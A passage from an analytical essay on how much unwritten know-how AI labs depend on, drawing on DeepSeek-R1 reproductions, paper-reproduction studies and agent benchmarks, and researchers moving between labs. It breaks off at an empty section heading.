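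Cottier acknowledges that the model has no term for time, though a team that makes more failed attempts will usually spend more and finish later. The model supports the view that a rich developer can make up for missing know-how by spending more, but it can't be used to estimate how many months a merged team would need.

### Reproducing DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-3, DeepSeek published the model's parameters. It also described the training method but did not release the training data or code. Within days, Hugging Face started Open-R1, an open project to rebuild the missing parts. Other groups tried the method on smaller models.

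DeepSeek had reported one such smaller experiment, which made a fairly clean comparison possible. It had applied its method to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and scored 47% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, *DAPO*, 2025) started from the same model, used the algorithm DeepSeek had published, and scored only 30%.

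The algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. The model writes several answers to each question, 16 in ByteDance's case, and a program checks whether each one is right. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each answer:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards in the group. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets −1, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is then −0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers like the right ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely.

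Yu and colleagues found several problems with this procedure and fixed them one at a time. The scores in the table are cumulative, so each row includes the changes above it.

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| GRPO as published | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Let unlikely words become more likely at each update | 38 |
| Penalise very long answers gradually | 41 |
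| Give every token the same weight | 42 |
| Replace questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50 |

The last change raised the score most. The team kept sampling until it had a full batch of questions with both right and wrong answers. Under the formula, if all 16 answers to a question are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that question. This happens more often as the model improves, so without the change, less of each batch would be useful.

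GRPO limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and the usual upper limit is a 20% increase. A token with a probability of 1% can therefore rise only to 1.2%, while the limit hardly restricts a token already at 90%. Under this limit, the model soon stopped trying unusual approaches and wrote nearly identical answers, so the team raised the upper limit from 20% to 28% and left the lower limit unchanged.

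With all the changes, the team passed DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps. It published the result on 17 March 2025, about two months after R1's release. Two more papers followed in April. *SRPO* (2025) reports 50.0% on the same test and 41.6% on a programming test, against DeepSeek's 47.0% and 40.2%. The test has only 30 problems, so the difference between 47% and 50% is about one problem. *VAPO* (2025) reports 60% to 61% in three separate training runs, a clearer lead.

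*VAPO* also shows how much the missing details could matter. It used PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second model to predict the eventual reward. The basic version scored 5%, and seven modifications raised that to 60%. Removing only the advance training of the second model lowered the score to about 11%, and removing only the higher limit for unlikely words lowered it to 46%. A team that tried only the basic version could easily have decided that PPO was useless for reasoning.

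It is hard to say whether these details were tacit. Yu and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had left critical details out of its paper. If so, they were secret, or perhaps nobody had thought to include them. Once the ByteDance team had worked out the details, it could write them all down, and the table above summarises them in a few lines. Recognising what was going wrong was harder. The team reports that small changes in data or settings could greatly alter the outcome, and that well-reasoned improvements often didn't have the expected effect. It learned to watch the length and variety of the answers, because the reward during training was often a poor guide to the final test score. A newcomer may still need some practice to apply that advice.

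*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* on 17 September, gave a fuller account than DeepSeek had published before. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek responded to independent expert reviewers by clarifying technical details, including the kinds of data it had used. One reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". The reviewers' questions seem to have drawn out information that DeepSeek could easily supply but had not included before.

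The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes the settings for the 32-billion-parameter experiment, but it came out six months after ByteDance had needed them. It also shows that the two teams had solved at least one problem differently. GRPO normally penalises a model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, and this penalty becomes a hindrance in a long training run. DeepSeek's engineers regularly replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model, while ByteDance's dropped the penalty altogether. So ByteDance had matched the result without recovering all of DeepSeek's method.

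The supplement contains another example of a small setting with a large effect. PPO has a parameter, λ, that controls how it assigns credit for the final result to earlier parts of an answer. Most open-source versions set λ to 0.95. In DeepSeek's test on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with that value but nearly as well when λ was 1. A merged partner could easily overlook a setting like that in DeepSeek's files.

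These results suggest that a strong team can fill the gaps in a published method in two or three months without help from the original team. They cover only the reinforcement learning stage of a fairly small model, and nobody had to repeat the pretraining. R1 itself was built on a model with 671 billion parameters. Few groups had a reason to reproduce R1 at that size, since DeepSeek had already released the finished model for download.

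### The lag of open models

In November 2022, two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could freely download a model clearly better than GPT-3. By late 2026, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only months. Most leading developers of open models are now Chinese.

Outside teams have matched each new level of ability reached by closed developers within months, generally without working alongside the people who reached it first. This is evidence against a large tacit barrier. Closed developers build each model on what they learned from the last one, so if much of that knowledge could pass only through long periods of working together, outsiders should have fallen further behind with each generation. Missing tacit knowledge can account for only part of the lag, which also includes time spent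 on planning, training and waiting for chips.

The followers had help, without which the lag would presumably be longer. Developers publish many of their methods, and DeepSeek's papers have been useful to its competitors as well as to academics. Researchers also take their skills with them when they change employers, as Irving did when he moved to DeepMind before it built Gopher.

A developer can also train its model on a rival model's answers, which is called distillation. This can happen by accident. DeepSeek reports that some of the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that its own model may have learned from them indirectly. It says it did not add such answers on purpose in the final phase of pretraining. A model trained this way can pick up some of a rival's abilities without its developers learning how the rival produced them, so the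 developers may be further behind in know-how than in ability.

DeepMind announced Gopher a year after it had finished training it. If closed developers still keep their best models private for a while, comparing release dates understates how far behind outsiders are.

Some of these complications matter less in a merger, because the partners would have the same help and could also read each other's unpublished papers, question the authors and train on each other's models with permission. The merged company might therefore get much of the benefit of a partner's methods before its staff had learned to use them.

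## Tests of how much can be rebuilt from papers alone

Too few teams have tried to rebuild a large model for us to estimate a reliable success rate, and a shortage of chips explains some of the failures. Most machine-learning papers describe something much smaller, which one person can often try to reproduce on a single computer. Researchers have tested hundreds of these papers, first by hand and more recently with AI agents, so there is better evidence of what they leave out and how outsiders can recover it.

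### Raff's attempt at 255 papers

Between 2012 and 2017, Raff tried to implement the methods in 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the authors' code. He succeeded with 162 of them, or 63.5% (*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, 2019). He generally counted an attempt as a success if his own code confirmed at least three-quarters of the paper's claims. He rarely suspected that the results of the other papers were false. He recalled that the usual problems were ambiguous notation, a missing step, derivatives he had to work out himself, and small unstated details that made a large difference.

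Raff emailed the authors of 50 papers. The first row of this table follows from his totals.

| Contact with authors | Papers | Reproduced | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None attempted | 205 | 139 | 68% |
| Authors replied | 26 | 22 | 85% |
| Authors did not reply | 24 | 1 | 4% |

The difference between the last two rows probably exaggerates the effect of a reply. Authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, and Raff acknowledges that a reply may have made him try harder. He also seems to have written to authors mainly when he was stuck, so 4% is a success rate for difficult papers. Still, the difference is too large to dismiss, and it came from correspondence alone, whereas Collins's laser builders usually needed visits as well as telephone calls. Raff must mostly have been missing knowledge that the authors could put into words once asked. He contacted nobody about another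 66 of the papers he failed to reproduce, so it is unknown how many of those failures a question would have resolved.

Clear writing also mattered. Raff recorded how many times he had to read a paper before he had a nearly complete implementation, and he reproduced every paper that needed only one reading. Another paper took him four and a half years of intermittent work. He reproduced papers that specified their settings more often than those that didn't. Whether a paper's code had been released made no measurable difference, but Raff deliberately avoided looking at released code.

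His success rate did not measurably rise over the six years. Practice may still have helped, because he began with well-known algorithms that had lecture notes and other guides, and later papers may have been harder.

Raff did worst on the papers closest to frontier training, those that needed a cluster of computers. He had access to a cluster but never reproduced any of them. He suggests that such papers may omit necessary details about how the machines are connected and how jobs are scheduled, though he could not test this. Much of that know-how has since become part of standard software. Raff was also working alone, and people who specialise in clusters might have done better.

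### What PaperRepro counts as tacit

AI agents can now make the same kind of attempt. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, describe an agent system called PaperRepro, which writes working code from a paper. They also define tacit knowledge precisely enough to build a test around it. Implementing a paper requires many decisions, such as how to prepare the data or which learning rate to use. Li and colleagues set out four levels of resources for settling them, each of which includes the one before:

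- R0 is the paper itself.
- R1 adds the papers it cites and their code.
- R2 adds the error messages, logs and scores that the agent gets by running its own code.
- R3 adds the code and results of many other papers that share the same practices.

A decision φ is tacit if

R0 ⊬ φ and R3 ⊢ φ

where ⊢ means that the agent can settle the decision correctly from those resources, and ⊬ means that it can't. In other words, the paper is not enough, but all four levels together are. Li and colleagues then sort tacit decisions by the level at which the agent can first settle them, and borrow the names of the three classes that Collins proposed in his later work.

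| Kind | What Collins means | What PaperRepro needs to settle the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | Knowledge that people could write down but have not | The code of papers that the target paper cites |
| Somatic | Skills of the body, such as riding a bicycle | Output from running its own code |
| Collective | The practices of a community, which people learn by taking part | Code and results from many similar papers |

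Of the categories PaperRepro borrows from Collins, only relational knowledge keeps roughly its original meaning. PaperRepro's "somatic" knowledge does not involve a body. An agent that reads an error message and corrects the shape of a table of numbers is learning by trial and error, as Raff did when he debugged his code. Collective knowledge, for Collins, is something like fluency in a language, but PaperRepro records it as a set of notes, which also improved the results of other language models that had no part in writing them. Knowledge that one program can write down and another can use is explicit, even if nobody had written it down before.

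More seriously, the definition leaves out every decision that the agent can't settle even with all four levels of resources. If an engineer chose a setting for a reason that appears in no file and that no affordable experiment would reveal, most people would call that a clear example of tacit knowledge, but this definition excludes it. The definition also depends on the agent. If a stronger model can work out a missing step from the paper alone, the step stops being tacit even though nobody has written anything new. PaperRepro therefore measures how much a particular agent can recover, which is useful, but not how much unwritten knowledge exists.

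### How close PaperRepro came

PaperRepro first has five language-model reviewers rank the papers that the target paper cites, and keeps those whose code looks most relevant. It then compares the target with each of them, sorts the necessary components into those to reuse, adapt or write, and assembles a first version. Next it repeatedly runs the code, compares the scores with the published ones and edits the code, until the difference is small enough or it runs out of attempts. Finally, it consults notes from earlier practice on 191 other papers. A lesson went into the notes only if it recurred in at least half of a group of similar papers and improved results on a separate set of 30.

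Li and colleagues tested the system on 40 recent papers about recommendation systems, time series and graph learning (which deals with networks of connected items). For each result they calculated the gap:

gap = |official score − agent's score| / the larger of the two

If the paper's original code scores 0.80 and the agent's scores 0.72, the gap is 10%. Code that doesn't run scores zero, so its gap is 100%. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04%, compared with 34.72% for AutoReproduce, the best earlier system, and about 80% for a simple general-purpose agent. All three used the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5. PaperRepro's gap ranged from about 3% for long-range forecasting to 25% for detecting anomalies in time series.

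The researchers also removed one part of the system at a time.

| Version of PaperRepro | Gap, recommendation systems | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Without comparing cited papers' code with the target | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Without notes from similar papers | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Without selecting the relevant cited papers | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Without running and revising its code | 49.6% | 52.3% |

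For recommendation systems, the four increases add up to more than 100 percentage points because the parts depend on each other, so these figures can't be read as shares of tacit knowledge. But running and revising the code clearly matters a great deal. It would also be the hardest part to repeat at the frontier, because an agent can train a small forecasting model dozens of times but not a model that occupies thousands of chips for months.

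Using cited papers without first selecting the relevant ones gave the second-worst result. A merged team searching its partner's old experiments would have the same difficulty unless someone who had worked on those experiments pointed out the important ones.

Two features of the test probably make the 10% better than it would be for frontier work. More than 70% of the code in PaperRepro's first versions for recommendation systems and time series was copied or adapted from other papers, so most of these papers must have been variations on methods whose code was already public. A frontier developer's newest methods may have no similar public code. The agent also saw the published scores while it revised its code, so it could have matched a score for the wrong reason. Experts who read the code gave it an average of 8.5 out of 10 for fidelity to the method, correct settings and completeness,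 which suggests that this was not the main reason the scores matched.

A merged partner could run the original code, so it would not have to reproduce finished models from papers. It would have to learn how to make the next model, and no test based on published papers measures that directly.

### Other tests of AI agents

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, came closer to model training itself. They used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small, 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three. Some of their inventions also worked in much larger models, notably the Muon optimizer that Arcee used.

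The benchmark has 19 tasks. In each, an agent gets the complete code of one record and tries to match the next. It may also get hints in the form of pseudocode (an outline of the program), a description in ordinary language, a short paper, or some combination of these. The main measure is the fraction of the speed-up that the agent recovers:

(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

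If the old record is 200 seconds, the new one is 180 and the agent's time is 190, the agent has recovered half of the speed-up. The researchers left out one record because its whole gain came from a newer version of PyTorch. Someone who had only the training script would have missed that gain.

Models from early 2025 struggled to match the known improvements even with detailed hints. They had all the code and a description of each improvement, so secrecy doesn't explain the failure. They seem to have lacked the skill to turn a correct description into fast code.

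That result is now mainly of historical interest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report by the evaluation organisation METR, that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, the kind of skill the speedrun requires.

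*PRBench* (March 2026) found a similar result in physics. It tested whether agents could reproduce the computed results of 30 papers, chosen by experts from more than 20 research groups at Peking University. All the agents were much better at understanding a paper than at carrying out its calculations accurately. If METR's doubling rate has held, the length of task that models can manage has doubled about twice since then, so the gap has probably narrowed.

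The best-known test is PaperBench, in which agents rebuild papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and graders use a marking scheme prepared with advice from the papers' authors. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) points out that benchmarks of this type rely largely on papers from around 2024. Newer models may have been trained on those papers, or on later code based on them, so a high score today could partly reflect memory.

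Newer benchmarks are designed to control what the agent knows and check what it produces. *NatureBench* (2026) describes one called AutoExperiment, which hides more and more of a paper's code to measure how much agents can restore. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which covers 12 research areas, the agent gets a paper, a working set of scientific software, and a specification that lists the conditions to test and the evidence required. Graders then rerun the submission from a clean start. The specification probably includes some of the details that Raff had to ask authors for by email, so success on this test is weaker evidence that the paper alone was sufficient.

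### Working out what experts know from what they do

All these tests start from what researchers chose to publish. A language model can also start from records of experts at work and try to write down the rules they seem to follow. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* tests this with mathematics tutors. It uses 700 real online conversations with pupils in the first five grades. Each conversation ends in a pupil's mistake, such as answering 99 for 6 × 9 + 2, and comes with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert.

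GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read examples of these replies and listed the steps the experts appeared to take. For comparison, the researchers used a three-step guide that an earlier team had compiled by interviewing expert tutors. They then asked 456 people who had never tutored mathematics to reply to five mistakes each. One group had no guide, and another had the guide compiled from interviews. The other three groups had guides by GPT-4o: one written without any conversations, one based on the conversations, and one based on the conversations but limited to three steps. Everyone saw the same three examples of expert replies.

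Novices given a guide based on the conversations scored closer to the experts than those given the experts' own guide. This is good evidence that experts leave out something useful when they explain their work, and that a model can recover part of it from their behaviour.

It is weaker evidence about model training, because the guides based on conversations mainly captured how experts communicate with a pupil. An engineer deciding whether to stop a training run needs a different kind of judgement, and a bad decision can waste weeks of computing. GPT-4o also rated the replies for usefulness, caring and sounding human, though experienced tutors rated a sample of 40 as a check.

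Still, a merged company could try something similar. It would have both teams' loss curves and a record of what the engineers did next. It could show engineers from each team the same curve, ask what they would do, and use a model to look for the rules that explain their answers. It would have far fewer examples than the tutoring study, since a run may have only a few dozen serious interventions. It is also often unclear afterwards whether an intervention was right.

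*Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) tests another possibility, interviews, using an agent that starts with only the name of a data table and its columns. The agent questions one employee after another about what the columns mean, rates its own description of the table, and decides whom to ask next. In 864 simulations it recovered the full description 94.9% of the time, sometimes without reaching the only specialist. But language models played the employees, and the knowledge to be recovered was a set of facts. Real engineers forget things, have little time and may not trust the other team. The method looks useful for finding out what a badly named setting does, but much less useful for teaching someone when to change it.

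### How much AI agents would help a merged team

OpenAI's figures give some idea of how much of the work agents can already do. The agents' estimated success rate is 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and EconoTimes reports that it rose from 13% in March to 35% in October on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assigned, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from better agents. It is also unclear whether the agents did worse on code that serves models (25%, against 79% for monitoring runs) because they lacked skill or because they lacked information that only a colleague could have given them.

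Anthropic reports a similar change. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading a task means doing most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. In one example, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

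If the partner's agents are this good, a merger should go faster than the older evidence suggests. On the first day, an agent can read a rival's entire code base and change history. It can compare the two teams' settings line by line, find when somebody added a puzzling line, and look up the experiment that led to it. New staff would once have spent weeks on this or, more likely, skipped most of it. Agents can also answer the questions that Raff sent to authors, if the answer is in a file. They don't get tired of being asked, which was a problem for the laser builders at Origin and Grimbledon.

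But an agent can't read what nobody recorded. If two engineers agreed in a corridor to abandon a method because its loss curve looked wrong, the code history may show only that the method was removed. An agent that finds it later might reasonably recommend trying it again. To learn why it was abandoned, the agent can ask the engineers, if they are still there and remember, or repeat the experiment. PaperRepro's results suggest that repetition works well when each attempt takes few resources, and DAPO reconstructed the missing details of R1's training in only about two months. Neither approach helps much when a fault appears only at full scale and everyone who saw it has forgotten it.

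The unrecorded part may also be getting smaller. When an agent monitors a run or fixes a bug, the software can keep a transcript of what the agent checked and tried, which few engineers would write. A team that has relied on agents for a year could therefore hand over much better records of its recent work than of its earlier work, though those records would cover the agents' tasks more fully than people's discussions about what to build.

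Such decisions still depend heavily on people, though perhaps not for long. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers criticised their agents' research judgement and, when they sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, credited those ideas to humans. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found that frontier agents struggled with research that has no fixed goal, but its researchers call the finding tentative and want a larger sample and tests of newer models. For a merger in late 2026, it seems safest to assume that agents would quickly pass on most of what is in the files, but that staff would still have to learn from each other which ideas are worth a large training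 run.

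## What happens when experienced researchers change laboratories

Researchers have carried that kind of judgement between AI companies for years by changing jobs. When a group of them founds a company, or joins one that is starting again, they have to train a competitive model without their former employer's code, data or chips. How long that takes is some evidence of how much useful know-how they brought with them.

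The table covers six such teams. Most of the dates and standings come from the companies' own announcements.

| Team (and where its experienced members came from) | Start | First serious model | Months | Standing at release | Known resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (OpenAI) | Early 2021 | Claude, trained in spring 2022 | About 15 | Held back until March 2023, then behind GPT-4 | $124 million raised by May 2021 |
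| Mistral (Meta, DeepMind) | April 2023 | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | 5 | Ahead of other small open models | €105 million in first funding |
| xAI (DeepMind, OpenAI and others) | July 2023 | Grok-1, November 2023 | 4 | Ahead of GPT-3.5, behind GPT-4 | Not published |
| Microsoft AI (Inflection) | March 2024 | MAI-1-preview, August 2025 | 17 | 13th on a public ranking by users | About 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips |
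| Thinking Machines (mostly OpenAI) | February 2025 | Inkling, July 2026 | 17 | Behind the best open and closed models | Recent Nvidia chips, number not published |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs (several rivals) | June 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 10 | Fourth on one index of model ability | Billions of dollars, chips not published |

Some of the starting points are arbitrary. Elon Musk registered xAI in March 2023, four months before announcing it, so its four months could also be counted as eight. Microsoft's 17 months are the hardest to interpret. The company could already use OpenAI's models, so it had less reason to hurry, and Mustafa Suleyman, who led the team, has said the contract with OpenAI restricted Microsoft's own work.

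Every team had a respectable model within a year and a half, but none led the field with its first one. Mistral and xAI were the quickest, but they also had the easiest targets. Mistral chose to build a small model, and Grok-1 beat GPT-3.5, which was about a year old by then.

### From a good model to a leading one

Reaching the frontier took longer. xAI took about 19 months from its launch to Grok 3, which topped public rankings in February 2025. By then it had built a cluster of more than 100,000 chips. Anthropic took about three years to reach the frontier, with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. Several of its founders had worked on GPT-3, so a lack of know-how probably doesn't explain most of that delay. Anthropic had far less money than its rivals at first, and it chose to keep its first model for safety research.

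Meta's case has the most detailed timeline. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Meta paid $14.3 billion in June 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer. Meta then recruited heavily, with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and many of the recruits came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

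Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the new laboratory spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining software and methods, including the architecture, the optimizer and the choice of data. To measure the improvement, the team trained a series of small models and fitted a curve relating computing power to performance. The new recipe needed less than a tenth of the computing power that Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous model, needed to reach the same performance. That is a large gain for nine months, but Llama 4 had been a disappointment and other developers had published useful methods in the meantime, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from what the recruits already knew.

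The result was uneven. daily.dev, summarising an article in The Next Web, reports that Muse Spark ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. It scored 42.5 on a test of abstract puzzles, where rivals scored about 76, but it led on a test of health questions. Meta had worked with more than 1,000 physicians on its health training data, and admitted to weaknesses in coding and long agent tasks. In July, Fortune (2026) found that the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, still trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models on one coding measure. A rich company can quickly buy health data from physicians. Training a good coding agent may depend more on know-how that Anthropic and OpenAI had built over several generations of models, though Meta may also have given coding a lower priority at first.

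Meta said it had caught up with its rivals when it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*). The following month it released Muse Wonder, which matched or beat its rivals' latest models on the benchmarks Meta published. Independent tests had yet to confirm this (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). If they do, the rebuilt laboratory took about 16 months to reach the frontier. Extra computing power must have helped in the later months, since *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) attributes part of the improvement to larger base models, trained at a data centre that draws about a gigawatt.

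Thinking Machines took longer to produce a model and did not reach the frontier with it. Contrary Research dates the company to February 2025, when Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it with several colleagues. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a model with 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for any one token, pretrained on 45 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

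6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about 35 times the computing GPT-3 needed, though the largest developers probably use far more. Thinking Machines acknowledged that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed. It scored 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software, compared with 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On Terminal-Bench, another test of agents, it scored 63.8, compared with 82.7 for GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model.

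The company had other work during those 17 months, including Tinker, a service for customising models, and it lost several founders to Meta and OpenAI. Less than four months after Inkling, it released a smaller second-generation model that, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), far surpassed its earlier models on the Artificial Analysis index. The company therefore probably spent much of the first 17 months hiring staff and building software and data pipelines, all of which two merged developers would already have.

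### What Yi Tay could take with him from Google

These dates don't show which kinds of know-how moved with the researchers. Yi Tay, one of those researchers, has described this in detail. Tay worked on large language models at Google Brain, then co-founded Reka, a start-up that trained its own models, and compared the two places in *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness* (2024).

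His judgement about experiments still worked at Reka. A large company would normally test its ideas on a model with 1 billion parameters, then 8 billion, 64 billion and 300 billion, keeping only the most successful ideas at each step. Reka couldn't afford that, so its researchers relied on what they call "yolo runs", in which they changed many settings at once and trusted their instincts. They needed very few short ablations to find the recipe for their models with 21 billion and 7 billion parameters. In less than a year, Reka matched Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5.

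Tay thinks their experience reduced the number of combinations worth trying, and that this is probably one of the simplest explanations for their success. In Cottier's model of talent and money, this would appear as a low K, the ratio of total compute to the compute used in the final run. Tay also admits that the yolo runs "fortunately turned out well". Researchers whose instincts were wrong at a start-up are less likely to have written about it, so we can't tell from his account how often such instincts are right.

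When Tay moved from Google to Reka, he had to learn new tools. His favourite Google software had little support outside the company, and colleagues who had never worked there would have found it hard to use. Reka chose PyTorch instead, which was new to him, and he spent his first few months struggling with ordinary tools such as git and Docker. He had not known that some software does not adjust automatically when a team changes how it divides a model across chips. For some outside code, he had to write a converter himself.

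Reliable clusters were an even bigger loss. Reka rented chips from several providers, and the quality varied greatly, even between clusters with the same chips from the same provider. Some needed only a few hours of engineering, while others failed every few hours because of bad cables or faulty chips. Some had file systems so slow that saving a checkpoint could fail. One provider accidentally deleted a checkpoint, and deliveries could be months late. The team built its own monitoring and checkpointing tools and installed its own file system. Each cluster seemed to need its own repairs, so a lesson from one did not always help with the next.

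At Google, Tay had once accidentally left a 20-billion-parameter model training for a month, and the run never failed. He was not sure whether Google's own chips (TPUs) were more reliable than GPUs or whether a skilled hardware team had fixed the faults before he noticed them. He had relied on that team's work without learning how to do it, and the British veterans of Los Alamos had a similar problem.

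Tay returned to Google DeepMind after a year and a half. In *Returning to Google DeepMind*, he writes that he had learned a lot about PyTorch, GPUs and other infrastructure outside Google, so he could also take new knowledge back with him.

A merger would bring the tools, clusters and support engineers along with the researchers, but managers would lose some of that advantage if they quickly moved everyone onto one team's software. Tay's experience suggests that even a very good researcher could then be slow for a few months, mostly because of unfamiliar tools and only slightly because of gaps in understanding how models learn.

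### Skills that laboratories guard

Nathan Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3 and wrote the Interconnects essay on training organisations, calls managing yolo runs well "a coveted skill". He also says the leading companies closely guard how they structure their training teams. His evidence includes private conversations with their leaders, so readers can't check much of it, but his account helps explain why Meta fell behind in early 2025 despite having plenty of chips and skilled researchers.

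In his account, a leading company usually has a small core team that makes the final decisions about a model. The company does only a few large pretraining runs a year, so someone has to decide which of many promising improvements go into the next one. The people training the models are the first to learn what is possible, and managers need to listen to them. An organisation fails when senior staff insist on a technical choice that experiments don't support, or when teams push their own work into the final model to get credit for it. The company may then have much good research but be unable to combine it.

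Lambert wrote that Google took the longest of the leading developers to get this right and that Meta still seemed to be looking for the right culture. Both had excellent researchers but seem to have lacked something like Sims's transactional knowledge. A company can't get all of that by hiring individuals, because part of it is people knowing how far to trust one another. If Lambert is right, adding a second team could make a good organisation worse for a while, because twice as many people would be promoting improvements for the same few large runs.

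According to Lambert, the Tülu 3 team evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints and ran about 80% of its experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters. Results from these experiments carried over well to larger models, but changing to a different base model was harder. Merged companies would face this problem if one team applied its post-training recipe to the other's pretrained model. Lambert thinks the project would have taken about a month less if the team had been working on the same thing all year, because starting up takes a lot of time. He estimates that two to four engineers could now apply the published approach, and that advancing the frontier takes about ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work.

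### DeepSeek and the Huawei chips

DeepSeek reached the frontier, or close to it, without hiring a group of veterans from the leading American companies. It began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund that already owned thousands of Nvidia chips, and released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution, studied the people credited on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work.

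DeepSeek took about 18 months, which is close to the times in the table and is good evidence that a strong team can manage without much direct contact with the leaders. It is weaker evidence that tacit knowledge is unimportant, because DeepSeek's engineers had built up their own by training several earlier models. They also had help from other developers' papers and, indirectly, from OpenAI's models.

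The same team had much more trouble when it changed chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips and could not complete a successful run, even after Huawei sent engineers to its office. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend for inference (running a finished model). The newspaper's sources blamed unstable chips, slow connections between them and weaker software. These are product faults, so the case does not show that Huawei's engineers knew something they couldn't explain.

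The Huawei and DeepSeek case shows that having experts in the same room may not be enough if none of them has done the whole job. Huawei's engineers knew the chips, and DeepSeek's knew how to train a frontier model. The laser builders Collins studied had a similar experience with advisers who knew all the details but had never built a laser.

The two companies have since made progress. In June 2026 a Huawei-led team post-trained a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters on about 1,000 Ascend chips, James (2026) reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, citing the Shenzhen government. But Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training. On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its software libraries. Shan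 and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe this as a trade in which DeepSeek supplies demanding workloads and engineering, while Huawei supplies chips and basic software. They think neither company could have done it alone.

DeepSeek now reportedly plans to train V5 mainly on Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, gives the date as 2027, and TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the story to industry sources who spoke to a Chinese newspaper. If the plan succeeds, at least a year and a half will have passed between the reported failure and a full training run. Huawei had to improve its chips during that time, so the delay doesn't measure how long the engineers took to learn. It still suggests a risk for a merger between a company that trains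 on Google's TPUs and one that trains on Nvidia's GPUs. The two could compare ideas within days but might need many months before either could run its largest jobs on the other's chips.

### Why these cases are hard to interpret

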